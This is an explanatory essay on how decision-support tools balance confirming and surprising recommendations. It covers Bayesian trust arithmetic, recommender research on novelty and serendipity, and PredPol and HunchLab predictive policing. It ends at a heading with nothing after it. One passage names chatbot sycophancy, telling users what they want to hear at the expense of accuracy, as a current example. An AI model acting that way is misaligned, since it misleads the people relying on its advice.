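# Balancing confirmation and surprise in algorithmic recommendations to human decision-makers

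## How advice fails by being too familiar or too strange

A decision-support tool is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such tools to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, police forces use them to choose where to patrol, and child welfare agencies use them when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. Engineers and lawmakers call this arrangement a human in the loop. The person is there to catch the system's mistakes and can accept or reject its output before it takes effect, but may also reject good advice.

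Users of these tools tend to complain either that they already knew what the output told them or that it can't be right. For example, a police officer may have patrolled a corner for years before software identifies it as a hot spot, a small area where recorded crime clusters. Disbelief usually arises when the output conflicts with the user's own reading of the case. Developers who try to reduce one complaint increase the other, because users doubt less predictable output more, and removing odd-looking items leaves more of what they already know.

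A confirming recommendation matches what the user would have decided without it. A surprising recommendation differs from what the user would have decided or expected, and it may be right or wrong. Adherence is how often users follow a tool's recommendations, and an override is a user's decision to go against one.

### What a recommendation can change

A confirming recommendation may reassure the user or save time, but a recommendation changes a decision only when it differs from what the user would have done and the user follows it. So the number of changed decisions is the number of recommendations, times the share that differ, times the share of those that users follow.

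The table compares three imaginary tools that each give 100 recommendations. For the last column, we assume that users accept every recommendation that matches their own choice.

| Tool | Recommendations that differ from the user's choice | Share of those that users follow | Decisions changed | Overall adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80% | 4 | 99% |
| B | 60 | 5% | 3 | 43% |
| C | 25 | 40% | 10 | 85% |

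Tool A's advice is nearly always obvious and tool B's is nearly always unbelievable, so they change about the same number of decisions. Tool C changes more than the other two combined. A manager who looked only at overall adherence would pick A, even though users would have made the same decision without it in 95 of its 99 "successes". Avoiding that mistake requires a record of what users would have decided alone, which an agency can get by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. Few workplaces do this because it takes time.

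Advice can also change a decision for the worse. On a question with two possible answers, each change either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. If C's advice is right in 7 of its 10 changes, users gain seven correct decisions and lose three, for a net gain of four. If it is right in 5 of the 10, the net gain is zero. If A's advice is right in all 4 of its changes, its net gain is four, the same as C's when C is right in 7 of 10.

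Designers usually hope for complementarity, where a person and a tool together decide better than either would alone. A user who follows every recommendation only reproduces the tool's decisions, including its mistakes, and a user who overrides every surprising one might as well not have the tool. Complementarity depends on users following surprising recommendations more often when they are right than when they are wrong, a comparison the table does not include.

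### Why a careful user can reject good advice

Some users surely reject surprising advice out of stubbornness, but a user who only applies the rules of probability will also reject it when the source's quality is unknown.

Suppose a user answers a series of questions, each with two possible answers. The user is 80% sure of each answer and is right 80% of the time. A source, which could be a program or a new colleague, also answers each question. The source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Its errors are independent of the user's, and nobody learns the correct answers, so the user can see only whether the two answers match.

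Over 1,000 two-option questions, a good source would match the user's answer 740 times and clash with it 260 times. The user is right on 800 questions, and the source is also right on 90% of those, which makes 720 matches. The user is wrong on the other 200, and the source is also wrong on 10% of those. That adds 20 matches, because two wrong answers to a two-option question must be the same. A useless source would produce 500 matches and 500 clashes.

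Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives the effect on trust. If the chance that the source is good starts at 0.50, one match raises it to 740 / (740 + 500), or about 0.60, and one clash lowers it to 260 / (260 + 500), or about 0.34.

The user also has to decide which answer to give. Before the first clash, the source's expected accuracy is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. Over 1,000 questions, the user would be right and the source wrong on 800 × 0.30 = 240, and the reverse would happen on 200 × 0.70 = 140. The two would therefore clash on 380 questions, and the user would be right on 240 of them, or 63%. The clash lowers the user's confidence in their own answer from 80% to 63%, but that answer is still more likely to be right than the source's, so the user keeps it.

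A user who drops the source may lose sound advice. A good source is right in 180 of its 260 disagreements with the user, or 69%, while a useless one is right in only 20%. A user who cannot yet tell which kind they have does better, on average, by keeping the source.

A record of earlier agreement can lead the user to switch answers when the source disagrees. The odds that a source is good are the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is useless. Each match multiplies those odds by 740/500, or 1.48, and each clash multiplies them by 260/500, or 0.52. Three matches in a row raise the odds from 1 to about 3.24, a probability of 0.76. The source's expected accuracy is then 0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 50%, or about 81%, just above the user's own 80%. If the next answer clashes, the user is about 49% sure of their original answer and switches.

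| Matches on earlier questions | Chance that the source is good | Source's expected accuracy | User's confidence after a clash | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 70% | 63% | Keeps own answer |
| 1 | 0.60 | 74% | 59% | Keeps own answer |
| 2 | 0.69 | 77% | 54% | Keeps own answer |
| 3 | 0.76 | 81% | 49% | Switches |

A user may therefore accept or reject the same surprising recommendation from the same source, depending on what came before it. This puts good sources at a disadvantage, because a good source matches the user on all of the first three questions only about 41% of the time (0.74³). If it clashes with the user on the first question, it then needs five matches in a row, instead of three, before the user will follow it on a clash, because one clash lowers trust more than one match raises it.

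The user's confidence also matters. In this example, someone who is 95% sure of every answer will never switch, however long the record of agreement, because even a source that is certainly good is right only 90% of the time. This is reasonable if the user really is right 95% of the time. But a user who feels 95% sure and is right on only 80% of questions will, by the same reasoning, always reject a source that is more accurate than they are.

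### How an echo earns trust

Under the calculation above, a source can gain undeserved trust without having any information of its own. A source that copies the user's answer matches it every time, so a user who considers only the good source and the useless source will raise the probability that it is good to 0.76 after three questions and to 0.98 after ten.

A pure copy never leads the user to a different answer, but it makes them overconfident in the one they have. With trust at 0.76, one more match raises the user's confidence from 80% to about 94%, although the answer is right only 80% of the time. At 94%, the user may skip a second opinion they would have asked for at 80%.

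A more suspicious user would allow for copying from the start. If the three possibilities (good, useless, copy) each begin with a probability of one third, then after three matches the probability of a copy rises to about 0.65 and that of a good source falls from 0.33 to 0.26. Unbroken agreement should therefore make this user less impressed, although most people don't react to agreement that way. The two users differ in whether they assume independent errors, an assumption that often fails in practice. For example, a tool trained on records of doctors' past decisions is close to a predictor of what doctors will decide next, including their mistakes.

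"Media Bias and Reputation", a 2006 paper by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, models a commercial incentive to confirm what news readers already believe. A reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit the reader's existing beliefs. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs, even if its readers want only the truth. In the model, this can leave both publishers and readers worse off. Software companies also have reputations to protect, and a company that tunes a product to user ratings or to how often users follow its recommendations has a similar incentive. Sycophancy in chatbots, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is probably the best-known current example.

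Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that the slant shrinks when readers get independent evidence about what happened. Feedback has a similar effect in the two-option example. If the user learns the correct answer after each question, a right answer from the source multiplies the odds that the source is good by 90/50, or 1.8, whether or not it matched the user's own view. A surprising answer that turns out to be right therefore raises trust from 0.50 to 0.64, whereas without feedback it would have lowered trust to 0.34.

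Feedback alone does not expose an algorithm that copies the user. If the user is right 80% of the time, so is the copy. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, the estimated probability that the copy is a good adviser still rises to about 0.82, because that record is more likely to come from an adviser who is right 90% of the time than from one who is right 50% of the time. Comparing the copy's answers with the user's would expose it, because it has never been right when the user was wrong.

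### Bias in both directions

Confirmation bias means giving more weight to information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias means following a system's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. When a recommendation surprises users, confirmation bias pushes them to override it, while automation bias pushes them to accept it. When it matches their view, both biases favor accepting it, so an observer cannot tell from a log of agreement which bias influenced them, or whether either did.

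Overrides are not much easier to interpret. A user who keeps their answer after a first clash is not showing confirmation bias, because even when the contrary evidence is given full weight, that answer is still 63% likely to be right. Confirmation bias is a more plausible explanation when a user still refuses to switch after ten straight matches from an independent source, because by then the source's expected accuracy is about 89%. Switching at the first clash would be a sign of automation bias, since the user's own answer was still more likely to be right. Calling a decision biased therefore requires knowing what the user had reason to believe about the tool, and most studies of tools in use record only what the user did.

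A user can also make both errors through selective adherence, which means following advice that fits a prior view or stereotype and ignoring advice that does not. Researchers have looked for this pattern in experiments with public officials, where the stereotypes concern the people affected by the decision. The user's overall adherence rate can still look normal, because following some advice too readily and dismissing other advice too readily may cancel out.

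### Familiar items in film, book and music recommenders

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books, music and groceries. Mistakes there do little harm, and researchers could be frank about how dull an accurate system can be. In *Evaluating collaborative filtering recommender systems*, Herlocker and colleagues (2004) gave the example of a supermarket program that suggests bananas to any shopper who has not yet picked some up. The suggestion is statistically accurate because nearly everyone buys bananas, but it doesn't help a shopper who already knows about them and has decided whether to buy them. Recommending the Beatles' White Album, their other example, is even less useful because most people who want it already own it.

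Researchers usually test a recommender by removing some of a person's past purchases from the data and checking whether the program can guess them. Herlocker and colleagues pointed out that this test rewards programs that make the most obvious suggestions. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) went further in *Being accurate is not enough*, arguing that a narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field, since the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful ones.

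In *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008) hid a random tenth of the links between users and items in data from Netflix, a music ratings site and the bookmarking site Delicious, then tested how well several algorithms recovered them. One algorithm strongly favours obscure items. In the Delicious data, its top 20 suggestions had an average of only 2.2 users each, against 346 for the most accurate algorithm. On this standard test, it did worse than a plain list of the most popular items. When the researchers hid only links to rarely collected items, it did better than the other algorithms, although every algorithm did worse than before. This suggests that a good part of what the standard test counts as accuracy comes from recommending popular items. The researchers also found that blending the obscure-item algorithm with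 the accurate one in the right proportions could improve both accuracy and variety. They did not ask any users what they thought of the results.

Around 2001, Sinha and Swearingen asked 19 people, mostly Berkeley students, to judge recommendations for *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*. Each participant tried three online recommenders, either for books or for films, and received suggestions from three friends, who could not name anything they had already discussed with the participant. Participants judged about 85% of the friends' suggestions to be good, compared with 46% of the systems'. Even so, 11 of the 19 said the best overall set came from one of the online systems, and seven mentioned the systems' ability to suggest things they had never heard of.

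Some of the systems' suggestions were books or films that the participant already knew and liked. Although these suggestions offered nothing new, Sinha and Swearingen called them "trust-generating", reasoning that a system that names several old favourites will probably be right about unfamiliar titles too. Their evidence is thin. The share of such items correlated at 0.32 with participants' ratings of the system's usefulness, which is not the same as trust. The researchers also did not deliberately vary the number of familiar items, so the systems that suggested more old favourites may have been better in other ways.

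The reasoning is sound, and in one respect it is stronger than in the two-option example. A reader who sees a favourite novel on the list has read it and knows it is good, so the match checks the list against a known answer. When a tool's output matches a doctor's first impression of a patient, nobody yet knows whether the impression was right, so the match is weaker evidence that the tool is accurate.

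The right number of familiar items in a list seems to depend on what is at stake for the user. Herlocker and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, people were more likely to say they would buy familiar items than new ones, but preferred newer suggestions when the material was free to download. They suggest offering more familiar items to new users and fewer later on. They also describe an experiment in which Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films while showing them a predicted rating that was sometimes their own earlier score and sometimes higher or lower. The new ratings shifted slightly toward the prediction, but people also liked the system less when its predictions were wrong.

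### Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity

Recommender researchers use three terms for qualities that an overly familiar recommendation lacks. An item is novel if the user did not know about it, and unexpected if it differs from what the user thought the system would suggest. It is serendipitous if it surprises the user, who turns out to value it and would probably not have found it alone.

In *On Unexpectedness in Recommender Systems*, Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin distinguish novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity using the example of a fan of action films. A new release by the fan's favourite action director is novel but hardly unexpected, since the fan was waiting for it. An old action film in which that director acts is unexpected, even if the fan knows the title, and the fan might well enjoy it. The latest romance could be a serendipitous find or a disappointment. The latest children's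 film is also novel, but so far from the fan's tastes that the recommendation will look like an error.

The simplest formula for unexpectedness is the surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability p that the user gave the item beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits. A recommendation that the user was certain to see has 0 bits, one with even odds has 1, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about 10. In the two-option example, the user at first expects the source to match 62% of the time (the average of 74% and 50%), so a match carries about 0.7 bits and a clash about 1.4. After three matches, the user expects a clash only 32% of the time, so a clash carries about 1.7 bits. The user acts on the later clash but not the earlier one, even though the later one is more surprising. Surprise leads people to reject advice only when the source has not yet earned much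 trust.

It is hard to determine p because nobody can observe a user's expectations directly. Zhou and colleagues substitute popularity, so that if k out of u users have an item, its surprisal is log₂(u/k). This is easy to compute, but it reflects users as a whole rather than the individual. An obscure jazz record scores high even for a collector who owns everything else by the same band. *What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) lists studies that instead measured unexpectedness as distance from the user's past choices, as difference from what a very basic recommender would have produced, or by asking people whether they were surprised. Two systems that both "increase unexpectedness" may therefore have done quite different things.

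Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin begin from the set of items that a given user expects, such as films already seen and others like them, and measure how far a recommendation lies from that set. They assume that each user has one preferred distance. Closer than that, an item looks obvious; much further away, it looks irrelevant. The value of recommending item i to user u is then, leaving out a random error term,

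U = q × r − λ × φ(δ, δ*)

where r is the user's rating of the item, q is how much the user cares about quality, δ is the item's distance from the expected set, δ* is the preferred distance, φ grows as the two move apart, and λ is how much the user minds. "We knew that" and "that can't be right" are penalties on either side of the same peak. The single peak is an assumption, and the trust example suggests that it should not stay put, since a user who has seen a source do well can reasonably accept advice from further away.

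Distance and surprisal both measure surprise at the moment a recommendation appears. In *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2023) instead measure its effect afterwards. They keep a statistical model of a reader's preferences, update it after each book, and define surprise as the amount the model changes. An improbable book that barely changes the model is therefore not very surprising. They tested the measure on the Goodreads reading histories of four users, after labelling whether each of 449 books was surprising to its reader at the time. Their measure agreed with the labels much better than distance-based measures did, though the sample of readers was small and the researchers supplied the labels themselves.

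Users' own accounts of serendipity are messier than any of these formulas. Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people and concluded that a serendipitous find has to feel fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and that each of these feelings can arise in several ways. A song from childhood, for example, can be serendipitous without being new. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) still found no agreed definition among researchers. They developed their own questionnaire because the most widely used one covers only novelty.

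For decision-support tools, the more important gap is in how recommender research defines value. Hasan and Bunescu compute serendipity as the user's rating times the surprise, with ratings from −2 to +2, so a surprising book the reader hated gets a strongly negative score. The user's rating is the right measure for a novel because readers cannot be mistaken about whether they disliked it, but a doctor who dislikes an alert can be mistaken about the patient. The alert therefore has to be rated by something else, such as what later happened to the patient, and that information often arrives late, or in an unusable form if the treatment changed the outcome.

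## Crime forecasts that officers called obvious

Crime forecasts, like medical alerts, are hard to evaluate because acting on them can prevent the event they predict. If officers patrol a corner where software predicted a break-in and nothing happens, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the burglar. The debate over PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, has therefore relied heavily on the opinions of officers, many of whom thought it pointed to places they already knew.

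The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler developed PredPol's method with the police in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz, California. For each shift, the software marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map, each about the size of a city block. Officers drove through these boxes between calls. Before the Santa Cruz trial, officers had decided for themselves how to spend that time, according to Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011). PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021.

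### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol adapted a model of earthquakes, which have a steady long-run rate in each area and tend to set off aftershocks. Burglaries and car thefts follow a similar pattern, because the same thieves come back or because whatever made one house an easy target also applies to the house next door. In the version that Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), put to the test, the expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

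λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The expected rate is the box's background rate, μₙ, plus a temporary rise after each earlier crime. The software estimated μₙ from the past year's crime reports. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime raises the rate by θω at first, and this increase fades faster when ω is larger. On average, each crime leads directly to θ more crimes. The software updated its estimates every morning and displayed the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

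Some invented numbers show why the background rate tends to outweigh recent crimes in the forecast. Suppose a block beside a shopping mall has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, or about 18 a year, and a quiet street has 0.005, or about two a year. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary on the quiet street raises its rate to 0.025, and half of the increase disappears within a week. Even on the day of the burglary, the street's rate is only half the mall's usual rate. The street would need three burglaries in quick succession to rank above the mall. The mall therefore stays on the list almost every day, and anyone who patrols the area already knows about it.

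The real maps showed much the same pattern. In the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), 97% of the model's boxes appeared again the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days, so a box that surprised an officer would probably be familiar within a few days.

### A trial against crime analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared the model with crime analysts, the police staff who study crime maps and reports. In Southwest Division and in two divisions of the Kent police in England, the model and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift. The researchers counted the crimes in each set on days when officers were not using those boxes, so that patrols could not affect the count.

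| Division | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Expected for random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The model did 1.4 to 2.2 times as well as the analysts, mostly with different boxes. Only 9% of the boxes overlapped in Southwest, and about 14% in Kent. The Los Angeles analysts tended to put their boxes wherever crimes had just happened, so only 27% of those boxes reappeared the next day. Most of the model's output was therefore surprising to an analyst, and it was better on average than the analyst's own choices. Patrol officers may have been harder to surprise, since they could know about long-running trouble spots that a map of last week's crimes would miss.

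The researchers also ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day, officers received either the model's map or the analyst's at random, and the two looked identical. On the model's days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime, which the researchers translated into a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels. On the analyst's days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

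This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because chance decided which map officers got but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they were free, which is more often on days with fewer calls, so low crime may partly explain the patrol time instead of the other way round. The estimates for the two kinds of map differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of roughly 0.7, so they are too imprecise to tell apart. Foothill Division used each kind of map on 62 days and recorded almost the same number of burglaries and car crimes, 346 on the model's days and 347 on the analyst's, although a trial of that size could easily miss a small benefit. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime programs, describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' days, but Mohler and colleagues reported no test of that comparison.

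Mohler and Brantingham disclosed that they co-founded PredPol, and three other authors sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial.

### What police said about the forecasts

In 2013 Zach Friend, a crime analyst with the Santa Cruz police, said in TechWell's *Predictive Software Helps Police Stop Crimes Before They Happen* that officers appreciated how the software had either "validated intuition" or given them a new area to focus on. PredPol's president, Larry Samuels, later gave rough numbers for this split in Route Fifty (2015), a news site for local officials. Samuels said that of 20 boxes, officers know the first three well and the next four less well, and have little or no idea about the rest.

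Samuels had a product to sell, but the claim is plausible given how the ranking works. However, the expected crime rate falls down the list, so the boxes officers knew least about were also the ones where a visit was least likely to matter.

By 2019, numerous departments had dropped predictive policing software because it did not help them reduce crime and mostly repeated what patrol officers were already finding out, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The Next Web's *Predictive policing AI is a bigger scam than psychic detectives* (2019) quotes the newspaper's report, in which Captain Andrew Rodriguez of Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said, "It wasn't telling us anything we didn't know." Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 over five years and called the results mixed, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

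Rio Rancho's police department also complained that a forecast was absurd. The software had marked a piece of remote desert as a hot zone for car theft after someone dumped a single car there, according to *Police Departments Begin Dumping Faulty Pre-Crime A.I. Programs* (2019), a blog post that draws on the same newspaper report. The formula could produce this result because, in a place with little crime, the twentieth box on the list may have a rate close to zero, so one recent theft is enough to put an empty stretch of land on the map. This could explain how the department found absurd forecasts at the bottom of a list that began with obvious ones.

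The fullest record of the complaint is Sandhu and Fussey's *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), which draws on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 members of four large UK police organizations. They included patrol officers, detectives, analysts and people building the software. Project leaders were mostly enthusiastic. One chief inspector imagined officers accepting patrol tasks on their phones the way Uber drivers accept rides.

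Many people who had used the tools were less impressed. The head of a digital policing unit found some of the output interesting but said some of it was obvious, such as shop theft in shopping malls. A detective inspector who had tried a domestic violence tool found that it recommended people and places she already expected, given their recent history. Specialists were especially skeptical, and one officer who worked on domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace that expertise. A few officers said they would switch the software off. Others would leave it running but rarely follow it, so a count of log-ins would still include them as users.

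The interviews cannot show how common these views were, because the researchers found participants through senior contacts and referrals. The researchers also didn't ask officers to mark hot spots on a map before seeing the forecast, so some hot spots may have seemed obvious only once they were on the screen.

### Redundant, inaccurate or circular

People who complain about crime forecasts often conflate three faults. A forecast is redundant if officers would have gone to the same places without it. It is inaccurate if its boxes have no more crime than the places officers would otherwise choose. It is circular if it reflects where police have been looking more than where crime happens. A forecast of theft at a busy mall may be accurate but still redundant. The box in the desert was probably useless, even though it was new to everyone.

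Police officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, told Sankin, a reporter at the news site The Markup, that the same software hadn't given them any new information. One of them, Captain David Guarino, also mentioned concerns about its accuracy. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 against crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place and shift. Among burglary forecasts, 0.1% matched.

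Both complaints can be true. An officer may know that a block has more break-ins than most and still find nothing there on nearly every shift, because even such a block may have only one or two a month.

The low hit rate also does not show that Plainfield's forecasts were bad, because The Markup did not compare them with random boxes or with officers' own choices. Crime is so rare on any one block during any one shift that every forecast of this kind will usually miss. The Markup measured the share of boxes that had a crime, while Mohler and colleagues measured the share of crimes that fell in a box. In the Southwest test, the model placed about 4,700 boxes and 46 crimes fell inside them, so at most 1% of the boxes had a crime, even though the model did more than twice as well as the analyst.

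Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day for a handful of crime types but never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day, so a patrol following the forecasts could expect to find little. Its officers don't seem to have acted on them. Police cars entered only 129 of the forecast areas, and officials said those visits were coincidences.

Some police officers, as well as outside critics, called the forecasts circular. Members of a UK intelligence unit told Sandhu and Fussey that the software could only repeat what officers had already entered. Police records depend on what victims report, where officers go and what they decide to write down. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study that The Markup (2021) recounts, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people used drugs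 throughout the city, but both the police records and the forecasts were concentrated in poorer, mostly nonwhite neighborhoods.

Patrols that follow such a forecast can make the skew worse, an effect one UK officer described as "hotspots get hotter". Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police records list 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. If a patrol always goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds a new one on half of its visits, the records will show 61 and 10 incidents after 100 visits. The first district will then seem to have about six times as much crime.

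In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues analyzed a less rigid version, in which the chance that police visit a district is proportional to its share of recorded incidents. If officers find slightly more crime per visit in one district, that district eventually gets nearly all the patrols, far more than its share of crime would justify. Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Ensign's team proposes giving less weight to incidents that officers find in places where the software was already likely to send them. Police can also vary the forecast randomly, as a trial in Philadelphia did.

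It is unclear how far this feedback loop applied to PredPol. According to KQED, the company replied that it used no arrest data and did not forecast drug crime, but the research group Upturn lists drug crime among the offenses the system covered. In Los Angeles, PredPol targeted burglary and car crime, which police learn about mainly from victims. For those crimes, the loop could even have the opposite effect, because a patrol that prevents thefts also reduces the number recorded in a box, which lowers the box's ranking.

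A later study of the Los Angeles trial, described in the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), found no significant difference in the proportion of minority arrests between days when police used the model and days when they relied on analysts. But the analysts worked from much the same crime records as the model, so the study cannot rule out a skew that both shared. The same caution applies when a forecast matches an officer's hunch, because both may come from the same past patrols.

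### How well officers know their hot spots

When officers say they already knew what a forecast showed, they are also claiming to know where crime happens, and researchers have seldom checked that claim. Jerry Ratcliffe and Michael McCullagh checked it in *Chasing ghosts?* (2001) by comparing where English police officers thought crime was concentrated with where records showed it was. The officers knew fairly well where residential burglary was concentrated but were less accurate about vehicle crime. By 2019 the LAPD was using PredPol only for vehicle crime, so officers there may have had more to learn from the map than they thought.

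In the 2015 trial, between 8% and 19% of the analysts' boxes, depending on the division, covered places that had no target crimes during the experiment. The analysts spent between one and a half and four hours a day on the work, but their choices did no better, statistically, than a simple map of the past seven days' crimes. Patrol officers have knowledge that analysts lack, but each sees only part of the city for part of the day. Many officers in Elgin, Illinois, believed that their training and experience let them make forecasts similar to the software's, according to a thesis by their police chief, Ana Lalley, quoted by The Markup. They may have been right, but agreeing with the software's forecasts would not prove that they could make similar ones themselves.

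### Knowing a place and patrolling it

Officers may know where the hot spots are and still not patrol them. The UK chief inspector who liked the Uber comparison complained that officers prefer city centers and fast main roads, so they miss the hot spots on side streets. A forecast can therefore match what an officer believes but differ from where the officer was about to drive. Under the definition used here, such a forecast is a surprising recommendation, even if the officer's first reaction is that everybody knows about that street.

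The best defense of a map that officers find obvious is that extra policing of hot spots can reduce crime even if officers already knew about them. Earlier research had found that it did so without necessarily pushing crime elsewhere, but the effect depends on officers spending time in the hot spots.

In the Los Angeles trial, the average stop in a box lasted 20 minutes, according to officers' log entries. The Inspector General's office later looked at vehicle-tracking data for January 2019 and found 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes. About 74% lasted less than a minute, and most of those were probably cars driving past. The two boxes with the most recorded officer time contained police buildings. The tracking data were also unreliable, since one system recorded 3,877 hours of patrol in the Devonshire area's boxes for the year and another recorded 901. The office could not tell whether PredPol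 had reduced crime. Sankin and colleagues asked 38 departments what officers were supposed to do on arrival, and some said they suggested sitting in the car and doing paperwork.

Officers who already know where crime happens can still learn something new about why it happens there. Researchers at Rutgers University developed risk terrain modeling, which combines crime reports with land-use information to look for reasons why crime clusters. Joel Caplan, one of the researchers, gave Sankin the example of a series of carjackings that all happened at gas stations near highway on-ramps and bus stops. An officer might know each gas station but never have noticed what they had in common. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis found that abandoned properties were a common setting for assaults, and local groups used the addresses to decide which lots to turn into housing or public spaces. Caplan had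 no figures on whether those changes reduced crime.

### Place-based forecasting after PredPol

The LAPD ended its PredPol contract in 2020 and blamed pandemic budget cuts. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was based, became the first city to ban predictive policing the same year. Santa Cruz Works' *PredPol* quotes the resolution, which allows an exception if the city council finds that a technology is scientifically valid and will not perpetuate bias. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that already owned a competing forecasting product, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

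Some customers had already lost interest in the forecasts. In 2022 Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic patrol guidance. The department chose the cheapest, which, like the middle level, offered maps of where officers had been and let the department pick patrol locations itself.

Police forecasting has continued under other names. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that many of the early programs had ended or changed, but that predictive analytics were now a common part of everyday police systems. An officer may therefore see a forecast on a patrol screen without thinking of it as a separate product to accept or reject.

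At the same workshop, Ratcliffe argued that forecasts should be compared with what police do now, which is often a sergeant sending extra officers wherever he or she expects trouble. Ratcliffe also cited a Swedish study in which past crime data alone worked nearly as well as more complicated combinations of data. A department could therefore get much of the accuracy by simply counting last year's crimes, but the resulting map would probably look even more familiar to its officers than PredPol's did.

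## A Philadelphia trial that varied its patrol forecasts

If officers tire of a map that shows the same blocks every day, the simplest remedy is to change the blocks. Philadelphia police used a mild version of this remedy in a 2015 trial of the forecasting program HunchLab. The program normally picked the map squares with the highest expected crime, but for the trial its developers made the selection slightly random. Researchers counted crimes and rode in the patrol cars, recording what officers thought of the squares.

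### What went into HunchLab

The Philadelphia software company Azavea built HunchLab. PredPol worked from the times, places and types of past crimes, whereas HunchLab could also use facts about a neighborhood. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists the trial's inputs, which include crime counts over periods from three days to a year, distances to schools and hospitals, the density of bus stops, household income, rents, vacant houses, and the day and season. Most of these change slowly or not at all, which is one reason to expect the forecasts to keep selecting the same squares.

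The program starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates squares likely to have a crime from the rest. The next tree corrects the first one's errors, and this repeats for several hundred rounds. Another model then converts the result into an expected number of crimes for each 500-by-500-foot square during a given shift. According to Upturn, police departments can give extra weight to the crimes they most want to prevent. Ratcliffe and colleagues could not say which inputs had mattered most in Philadelphia, because the log files were no longer available after Azavea sold HunchLab to ShotSpotter, another police technology company, in 2018.

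The Marshall Project's *Policing the Future* (2016) describes how police reacted to HunchLab elsewhere. In Lincoln, Nebraska, its forecasts mostly matched what police already knew. In St. Louis County, Missouri, patrol officer Thomas Keener saw that one square covered some dollar stores where he had caught shoplifters, and he would probably have gone there anyway. Sergeant Colby Dolly, who had researched the software for the department, was more impressed by some squares on residential streets. After 16 years in police work, Dolly doubted that a person could have singled them out. Dolly counted the surprise in the software's favor, but a bad forecast can also include unexpected streets, and the department did not yet know whether the program affected crime.

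### Why the squares moved

The reason on record for randomizing patrol forecasts in the Philadelphia trial is officer boredom. Ratcliffe and colleagues report that HunchLab's team had used the software in another city, where officers said that going back to the same location again and again had become boring. Bored officers might spend less time in the forecast squares and so weaken the trial. The researchers therefore agreed to a minor randomization among the highest-ranked squares in each district, which they acknowledge made the forecasts less accurate. Random selection could also stop offenders from learning where patrols will be, or spread police attention so that no block gets too much of it.

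Azavea did worry about over-policing. Its *Why We Sold HunchLab* mentions tracking how long officers patrol an area and leaving arrests out of the data as safeguards, but does not mention random selection. In St. Louis County, Dolly asked for two squares in every patrol area, rich or poor, and only for serious crimes that people report by calling 911. Azavea may have seen other advantages in varying the squares, but Ratcliffe and colleagues give only the one reason.

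Shapiro (2019), in *Predictive Policing for Reform?*, is skeptical of technical fixes of this kind, and argues that HunchLab's attempts to make patrols fairer led to new ambiguities and trade-offs, and to experiments based on claims that nobody could disprove. That criticism concerns bias, but the remedy for boredom has a similar weakness. The makers can credit the variety if officers stay interested, or say that the squares needed more of it if they don't. Only a comparison with an unvaried map would show whether variety keeps officers interested.

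### How much coverage variety costs

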